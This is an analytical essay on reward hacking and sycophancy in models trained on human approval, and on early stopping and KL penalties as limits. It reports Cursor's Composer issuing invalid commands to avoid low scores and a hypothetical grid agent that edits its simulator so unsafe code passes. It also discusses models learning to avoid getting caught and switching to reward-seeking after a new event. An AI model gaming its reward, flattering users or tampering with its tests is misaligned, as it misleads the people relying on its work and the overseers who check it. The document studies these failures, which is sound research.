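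An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a compliment, although bad code also stays if nobody notices it. Still, Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the low score. Cursor then began counting those attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

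Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because users trying to get something done will complain, and each complaint helps the company fix the reward. This is plausible for code, which people run, but less so for reassuring financial advice. Models can also game rewards that don't come from human raters. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes unexpected reward hacking on tasks where automatic tests supplied the reward.

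Meta trained on a different kind of approval, tuning the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to keep people chatting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of this model. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after launch increased engagement. The share of cases in which the model followed its instructions also rose, from 59.2% to 84.8%. Training for engagement can't explain all of that improvement, because the process also included training on written examples and annotators' corrections of characters who broke their instructions.

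The reward model rated the failed version's answers above the previous version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Use of the product fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It also relies mainly on trained annotators, because it found users' reactions too noisy even after filtering.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out another weakness of live trials, which is that users change what they ask for in response to the model. A model that ends its answers by offering an easy next task can raise its average score without getting better at anything, because it now does easier work.

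### How sycophantic current models are

Researchers mean several things by sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image too much. A model could easily do well on one test and badly on another.

Companies have reduced sycophancy since the GPT-4o update. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of its successor, GPT-5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that overly discouraging or moralizing replies were slightly more common.

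Independent tests are less encouraging. *FIGS* (September 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. They were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A one-line instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also became significantly colder towards users. The models can evidently be more candid than they are by default.

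Progress in reducing sycophancy has also been uneven. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise was statistically clear but small. So training on approval doesn't necessarily make each generation more sycophantic than the last, but developers can't assume that sycophancy will fall as models improve.

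### Separating training pressure from raters' mistakes

In the idealized arithmetic used earlier, $t$ steps of training change the log-odds of flattery by $t\eta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the lead that flattering answers have in the scores. Raters' mistakes contribute to $\Delta$, and training supplies $t\eta$. If either factor is zero, the log-odds don't change. The failures in this section therefore needed both factors, and an experiment can only show how much the result changes when one of them changes.

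Testing a finished model can't show how training on approval changed its answers. Shapira and colleagues note that most sycophancy tests establish where the behaviour occurs but not what caused it. Testing the same model after each stage of training can narrow the cause to one stage, but it can't separate the effect of the raters' mistakes from that of the training pressure, because both enter at the same stage.

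Liang's design is better because it changes only what the raters know. As training went on, true utility fell steadily when raters gave immediate ratings but rose when they rated with hindsight, after seeing the outcome.

Wen's team ran a similar check by rewarding the model for correct answers rather than for approval. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than it had under training on approval. But training for correctness can produce right answers that people have little reason to believe. On the passages, raters often marked themselves unsure because the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well.

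Researchers can also build a mistake into the reward deliberately, without having to fool a rater. For *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), they added half a standard deviation to a reward model's score for any answer containing the word "absolutely". Over 100 training steps, this moderate bonus led models to use the word in nearly every answer.

The corrected version of Wen's experiment adds a third factor, whether the model can do the task. The model could only improve its persuasiveness when the passages were cut short, but answering correctly was rewarded more when it had the full text. A developer who finds that a model bluffs on certain questions should therefore check whether it had the information to answer them, as well as what the raters rewarded.

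### How much real work remains

In Liang's study, training on immediate ratings left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In the corrected version of Wen's experiment, training on general preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. Both studies used models of modest size and rewarded answers for being preferred. The results differ so much largely because the reward model in the corrected experiment had access to the facts that mattered and Liang's raters didn't.

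Results from commercial products fall between these. Composer's edits lasted slightly better, Meta's characters followed instructions much more often, and OpenAI withdrew a bad update within days. None of these models stopped doing real work. Even the models in Wen's original experiment got no worse at their tasks overall, but they didn't improve either, while people came to think more highly of them. Current models also flatter users in many of the tests designed to elicit flattery, but these tests don't show what share of their ordinary answers suffers.

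For tasks that people can check, the evidence supports fairly well the claim that a model trained on approval will mostly do real work. But the argument from professionals starts from clients who can't check. The accounting assistant's raters can't see the contracts, so they are in much the same position as Liang's customers before they opened the box.

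## Stopping training before quality falls

A developer can stop training a model before it has learned everything its raters would reward. In the experiments on over-optimization, quality rises before it falls, so stopping near the peak keeps most of the improvement and avoids most of the damage. People do something similar without planning to. A new auditor soon learns that clients like clear reports and prompt replies, but may never learn which omissions they would also like.

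This answer to the reply requires only that the good effects of training come before the bad ones. It works even if raters make mistakes and the model's motives are unknown.

### The curve

The main evidence that they do comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized against each proxy using both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning, and shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averaged zero.

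The results are simplest in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Both values differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it still worked at 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

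These curves are averages over many questions, and scores on single questions are much more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

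Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while using 8,000 different ones clearly improved results.

The size of the model being trained mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, since a more capable model might have exploited the proxy sooner. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested only two sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

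They also varied the KL penalty. Runs with a stronger penalty settled at a lower divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. In their experiments, then, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, with no matching gain in the gold score. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

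### Stopping too early and too late

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, we set the slope of the curve to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \quad\text{and}\quad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when $d^* = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. If training continues, all of that gain is lost by $d = 12.2$.

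Changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ moves the peak, but the curve keeps the same shape around it. At $x$ times the peak distance, a model has $x(1-\ln x)$ times the peak gain under reinforcement learning, and $x(2-x)$ times the peak gain under best-of-$n$.

| Distance, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
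| 0.75 | 97% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 3 | −30% | −300% |

Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A developer who stops after half the number of steps at which quality peaks therefore keeps 85% of the possible gain, while one who trains for twice that number keeps 61%, so stopping early is safer when the peak is uncertain.

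### Why quality falls at all

Quality can keep rising however hard a developer optimizes an imperfect proxy. Suppose each answer's proxy score is its true quality plus random noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, half a point of quality, so more optimization always raises average quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure too far depends on how common very large errors are. If the gap between the measure and the goal has a long tail, so huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, optimizing the measure can damage the goal. With other kinds of error, optimizing too far may just be useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which doesn't assume that the errors are independent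 of the goal, adds a harmless case in which the measure stops distinguishing good from better near the top, but the goal still reaches its maximum.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in their own curves mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after that stops improving answers.

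Similar curves appear in other kinds of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied three methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well. Models allowed to move far from their starting point were often at their best after seeing only a quarter of the data. However, the largest model declined little or not at all under one of the methods.

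In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which covered thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. A fall is therefore common enough to plan for, but a developer can't assume that every run will have one.

### How much optimization the data can support

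In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias published *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which asks how far a developer should go with a given number of comparisons. They treat possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers are relevant to any one prompt. The average gain in quality is then at most about

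$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because comparisons help the developer find the best of the answers compared, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The formula suggests a KL budget of about $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, but the data can't support any further gain beyond that point.

Doubling the number of comparisons adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, to the useful budget. If $pM$ is 100,000, the budget is 11.5 nats and the largest possible gain is about 4.8 standard deviations. Doubling the data raises these to 12.2 nats and 4.9 standard deviations. Doubling the original gain would take $10^{20}$ relevant comparisons. Under these assumptions, a developer can't make much more optimization safe by hiring more raters.

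The researchers used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the value of $n$ at which best-of-$n$ gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve still explained about 95–96% after noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, $\ln M$ fit about equally well.

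The experiments support the predicted height of the peak more strongly than its location. The 0.69-nat rule comes from the theory, and the full formula also requires $p$, which is hard to measure. Best-of-$n$ with 8,192 answers reaches only about 8 nats, which may be too little to test the budget the theory suggests for the largest datasets. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a developer can't apply these budgets directly to a training run. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and actual training as future work.

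### Very capable optimizers

With today's models, optimizing too far usually produces worse answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when the optimizer is extremely capable. Their hypothetical AI knows its environment well and chooses the course of action that scores highest on a fixed objective, which judges only outcomes and not how the AI brings them about.

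Their example is a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent raises the limits, which reduces outages, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would not have created this risk, because nobody would have accepted its code.

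The designers could forbid this particular trick, but there are too many others to list. To make the argument precise, Marklund and colleagues compare two AIs. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes, so it will mostly leave the world roughly as it was. The second is very capable but pursues an objective unrelated to those wishes, and will probably produce a world the designers consider nearly worthless. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value to the designers falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, chosen to lie between the values of these two outcomes.

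To stay above the threshold, the proxy objective has to contain a minimum amount of information about what the designers really want:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big)$$

Here $v$ is slightly above the average result of pursuing an unrelated objective. The divergence, measured in bits, is between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$. $q$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $q$ is small, most of the good outcomes on the designers' list will turn out to be impossible, so the list has to be long.

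How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.001 and $q$ is one in a million, the designers need about 4 million bits. One comparison provides at most one bit, so they would need at least 4 million comparisons. That is 13 times as many as Aouad and colleagues used, but a large company could collect them. If $v$ is instead one in $2^{1000}$, the minimum rises to about 500 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, suggesting that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes.

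The result also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so evidence that the designers would hate a blackout in one city would be no evidence that they would hate one in the next. Human preferences aren't independent in this way, and reward models are useful only because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same value, and that the AI generalizes perfectly within each group. The same formula applies, but $q$ is now the chance of reaching a group.

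They argue that $q$ may still be tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. That seems plausible for narrow groups of outcomes but not for broad ones. A capable agent could nearly always achieve some version of "the grid runs normally and nobody tampers with the safety limits". If $q$ were one half, the 4 million bits in the example would shrink to eight. So the theorem shows that catastrophe follows if good outcomes are rare and preferences generalize badly, but whether those conditions hold is still the main point in dispute.

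### Goldilocks' Law

The same paper supports early stopping. Suppose the AI weighs its proxy reward against a KL penalty that keeps it close to an uninformed starting policy $P_0$. It then chooses the policy $P$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

A large $\lambda$ means little optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designers can provide, some combination of proxy and $\lambda$ gives a better result than the uninformed policy. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the equally promising uninformed policies could turn out better than others.

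If a proxy is even slightly correlated with what the designers want, a small enough move towards higher proxy scores is an improvement on average. The harm comes from larger moves, which take the AI to outcomes where the correlation no longer holds.

But the theorem doesn't give the right value of $\lambda$ or guarantee that the developer's proxy is one of those that work. The improvement could also be tiny, and it is measured against an AI that does nothing useful. The researchers count early stopping and KL penalties as limits on capability, which they note also reduce how much good an AI can do.

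They leave open whether the danger applies to a model that finished training before release and no longer changes. Such a model isn't directly maximizing its training objective, though it might still behave as if it were. In the three-motive example, desire for the score had less than 2% of the influence after 58 steps, so stopping then would have left a model that mostly cared about other things. But stopping early doesn't remove a motive that selection has already produced, such as a desire for approval.

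### Finding the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton could see the peak because they had the gold scores. An ordinary developer doesn't have them, and the proxy score keeps rising past the peak. Other training statistics don't help much either. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between the quality of a model's answers and either its training loss or how accurately it predicted people's preferences.

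Guessing is risky because the position of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. If a developer in the earlier example believed $\beta$ was 0.3 when it was really 0.4, they would aim for $d = 10.3$ instead of 4.5 and lose 62% of the possible gain.

Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule that needs no gold scores during training. They represent the proxy and the true reward as arrows pointing in the directions that would increase each fastest. The developer supplies an upper limit, $\theta$, on the angle between them. Early in training, small changes in behaviour bring large gains in proxy reward, but these gains shrink as the easy improvements run out. Training should stop when

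$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{size of the change in behaviour}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{the largest possible ratio})$$

For instance, if the angle is at most 30 degrees, the developer stops when changes bring less than half the largest possible gain. The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it stops training early, and the average loss ranged from 10% to 44% of the reward across environments. If the true angle is larger than the developer thinks, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgement, which again requires someone who can recognize good work.

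Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to make the search easier. They argue that, as selection gets stronger under best-of-$n$ and similar methods, true quality either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. A developer could then find the best $n$ from a single batch of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could perhaps come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use every time.

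They state this for any measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose we rank answers by how much raters like them. The bottom 90% are good. Above them are flattering answers, then excellent ones in the top 0.1%, then fraudulent ones in the top 0.001%. Best-of-$n$ gives a good or excellent answer 90% of the time when $n$ is 1, 5% when it is 50, 94% when it is 5,000 and almost never when it is a million. Real reward models may seldom behave this way, but a developer who finds one peak in quality as $n$ grows shouldn't assume it is the only one.

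*EvalStop* (2026) takes a more practical approach and stops training when the model's scores on separate tests begin to fall. In simulations, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimizing, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules, such as stopping every run at a fixed point, did much worse. The next step is to test it on data from real training runs.

All these methods need a measure of quality that is better than the proxy. Developers often have one for code or mathematics, but they may not have one for the accounting assistant, because the people who check each saved version can't see the contracts either. If these checkers prefer the reassuring versions, their ratings will keep rising while the audits get worse. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, when the users who tried the update before release liked it.

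This problem also limits the curves, which measure the gap between a reward model and the judge it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the curves don't capture the further gap between people's ratings and what people really want. A developer can reduce the first gap by collecting new comparisons partway through and training a new reward model. Under their simplest assumptions, each new reward model starts a new curve, so four rounds that each stopped at the peak would produce four times the gain of one, though they don't expect this to hold for an unlimited number of rounds. But the new comparisons come from raters who make the same mistakes as before.

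If raters prefer the wrong answers from the start, quality may never rise. In Liang's shopping experiment, training on immediate ratings made customers steadily worse off, so the best time to stop was before the first update. Early stopping should also protect less well against flattery than against elaborate deception, because flattery appears earlier in training.

### The incentive to continue

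Even a developer who knows where quality peaks may train past that point, because approval is still rising there and a company that stops will get lower ratings than a competitor that doesn't. At twice the peak distance, the competitor's model has lost 39% of its gain in quality, but users who can't check the work will only notice that they like it more. The company that stopped can't easily show them that its own model is better. A cautious stopping rule like the one from Karwowski and colleagues adds to the company's disadvantage, since it gives up some real quality as well as some approval.

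Competition is less of a problem where customers soon find out whether the work was good. A coding model that writes programs that look good but don't work will lose users, so its developer has a commercial reason to stop training before quality falls. DeepSeek and Amazon's researchers kept their training on preferences short without outside pressure, but they were avoiding damage they could measure. Competition and self-interest do little to prevent damage that neither customers nor developers notice.

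### Stopping changes to desires

Byrnes doubts that simply stopping training would work, even without competitors. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) discusses a future brain-like AI that would have one learning process for facts and another for desires. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires match its reward, including the reward's mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. The obvious solution is to stop changing the AI's desires at some point but let it go on learning facts.

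Early stopping works against ordinary overfitting because a system tends to learn the simple, true pattern before the noise. Byrnes's first objection is that he sees no reason why "don't be misleading" should be simpler than "don't get caught being misleading". He expects the AI to learn the second one first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. If so, stopping early would leave the AI with the desire to avoid getting caught.

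Stopping too soon, or under-sculpting, also has dangers. One is that the AI's final desires may depend on accidents, such as which experiences came first. Byrnes is more worried that desires built on vague concepts will fail in new situations. Suppose an AI wants "human flourishing" and has to judge a new technology that fits one part of that idea but not another. A person would keep thinking about it and noticing how they felt. An AI whose desires no longer change, and which never had human feelings to consult, might reach a judgment that people would find appalling.

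This weakens the comparison with a person who never fully optimizes for approval. People don't stop learning what to want after their first few years at work. Byrnes thinks selective learning protects them. They learn what compassion is from people who are physically present, but being away from people doesn't make them unlearn it, so most of them don't gradually learn to exploit absent friends.

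One commenter pointed out that the two dangers aren't opposite ends of a scale with a safe middle, because an AI could have both problems at once. Another argued that models like Claude already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, using what they learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, and attributed this mainly to their imitation of people. He expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence, and expects that people will eventually build a kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people. He also treats the usual RLHF methods for keeping a model close to its starting point as a separate matter, because they limit changes in behaviour rather than desires.

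Byrnes's account of compassion suggests a different way to stop, though he offers no complete solution. A developer could train the model on approval only in episodes where raters have what they need to judge the work, and not update it on the rest. The accounting assistant would then learn only from raters who had read the contracts. It might still behave differently once it could tell that nobody was able to check its work.

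## Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point

With early stopping, someone has to decide when to stop training. A KL penalty instead builds the limit into the reward, so a change in behaviour is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the added penalty. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty for flattery, which depends on how often the base model already flatters.

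### The best policy under a penalty

For each prompt, the developer wants the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain which policy that is. We can write both terms as a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

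Now let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$ over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The objective becomes $J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, where each response's probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula holds whether the reward comes from raters or from automatic checks.

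Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the evidence more weight. Suppose reassuring answers score 0.5 more than candid ones, so that raters prefer them 62% of the time, or by odds of about 1.65 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training multiplies the odds of reassurance by 1.65. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^5$, or about 148, as if ten independent raters had each given the same evidence. That would be reasonable if the raters' errors were independent, but they aren't if none of the raters can see the contracts, and then the other nine opinions add very little to the first.

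Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and that in practice it makes a model's writing repetitive and less fluent. With a penalty, if several responses tie for the highest score, the best policy keeps them in the same proportions to each other as in the base model. By contrast, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that training without a penalty leaves only the successful strategies that were most likely at the start. A candid answer that scored as well as a flattering one could therefore disappear because it was less common at the start.

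In the idealized case, choosing the penalty $\lambda$ is equivalent to choosing when to stop training. Each of the idealized training steps described earlier multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\eta \hat r}$, so $t$ steps produce the penalized optimum for $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. A penalty of 0.1 gives the same policy as stopping after ten steps with $\eta = 1$. The earlier run of 78 steps, which took reassurance from 2% to 98%, corresponds to a penalty of about 0.013.

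Real training differs from the formula in two ways. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, but that penalised models earned more proxy reward at the same divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes this as a sign that they had learned a somewhat different policy. Ordinary updates are also slow to increase rare behaviours, so a model whose training stops early will show them less often than the formula predicts. A penalised model trained for long enough will reach the formula's level. Stopping early may therefore protect better against very rare behaviour than a penalty that allows the same amount of flattery.

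### Cheap flattery and expensive forgery

Suppose the base model reassures the client 5% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If reassurance has an advantage of 0.5, the odds of reassurance rise from 0.053 to about 7.8, and the model reassures 89% of the time. This happens even though the penalty applies in full and the raters only mildly prefer reassurance.

Now consider a scheme that the base model would try one time in a billion, such as forging a consistent set of documents for the two doubtful sales. The same advantage leaves its probability at about 1.5 in ten million. To become as likely as not, a behaviour with a small starting probability $p$ needs an advantage of about

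$$\lambda \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

which is 2.1 here. Raters would have to prefer the forgery about 89% of the time. That is a demanding condition, but a rater who believed the documents might well meet it.

Making a behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats, where $p$ is its probability under the starting model. That is 3.0 nats for the 5% behaviour and 20.7 for the one-in-a-billion scheme. A cap of, say, 2 nats would stop the model from always carrying out the scheme, but because KL divergence is an average, the model could still carry it out about 11% of the time.

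| Starting probability | With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an advantage of 0.5 | Cost of making it certain | Highest share with a cap of 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 3.0 nats | 82% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 6.9 nats | 39% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 13.8 nats | 18% |
| One in a billion | 0.000015% | 20.7 nats | 11% |

A cap on average divergence is a poor safeguard against something that should never happen, such as an auditor forging documents, because it can still allow forgery for one client in nine. A fixed penalty works better, as long as forgery offers only a modest advantage. Neither does much to reduce flattery, which the base model learned from human writing and already produces often. The penalty also depends only on how unusual a behaviour is, so if the base model is candid 5% of the time, the penalty resists an increase in candour just as much as an increase in reassurance.

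### When a few scores are wildly wrong

These examples assume that the reward model overrates bad answers by a moderate amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when a few answers get enormous undeserved scores. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and distinguish errors by how quickly large ones become rare. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if

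$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } s > 0$$

which means that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Errors that follow a normal distribution are light-tailed.

They prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. For example, suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so that scores above 1,000 occur one time in a billion. A policy that produces them one time in a thousand has an average score at least 1 point higher and a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million one time in a million raises the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the chance of a score above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 1 nat. In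 the heavy-tailed case, the average score can keep rising while nearly all of the model's answers stay the same, so its work hardly improves.

If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. This conflicts with the experiments on over-optimization, where quality fell. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the scores are accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary answers that were overrated by chance, so selecting harder doesn't find the best answers. The penalty can't ensure a good result here, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

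The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of text. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings followed the same pattern. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains. The best string scored about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3 for the chat model's responses, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing that string 1% of the time would increase the chat model's divergence from its starting point by about 13 nats and its average reward by about 0.02, so training with the penalty would not favor it.

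This is good evidence that the tested models weren't vulnerable to the worst kind of failure, though the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Developers can rule out the problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range, as a five-star rating does, but that may distort rewards such as trading profits, where rare, huge gains and losses matter. The result is only moderately reassuring for the accounting assistant, because flattery earns a small undeserved bonus on a great many answers, and that does damage even when errors are light-tailed.

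### Staying close to an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can stay close to a base model that imitates people and still do things those people would never do. Suppose an honest accountant never forges anything, and a model that imitates the accountant forges one time in a billion. Training on the accountant's records keeps the divergence from the accountant to the model small, and here it is practically zero. But the divergence from the model to the accountant is infinite, because the model sometimes forges. A trained model that forges every time is about 20.7 nats from the imitation, so a penalty that allows that much divergence leaves room for it to forge every time.

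A careful imitator will leave many such possibilities open, especially in situations its training data didn't cover. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that the human is honest. Another is that the human is honest until some new event happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both predict the same behaviour until the event, so no amount of data from before it can separate them. The imitator gives the second less weight only because it takes longer to state. If stating it takes 30 more bits, it gets at least about a billionth of the first one's weight. A trained model can then switch to reward-seeking after the event and add at most about 21 nats of divergence from the imitator in total, even if it seeks reward for the rest of its life.

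More training data helps very little. With more data, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The ideal imitator can't be built, so the team looked for a similar pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward, half the maximum. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was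 the natural continuation. With a cap of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. A second language model judged the original Mixtral's conversations better than the trained agent's 85% of the time with the 10-nat cap and 89% of the time with the 20-nat cap.

Ten nats are enough to make an event certain when its original probability was about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. Their agent had found behaviour that was unlike people but easy for an imitator to continue. The experiment doesn't test every step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. It does show that developers should count divergence over a whole conversation rather than per word, since a single high-divergence switch can change everything that comes after it.

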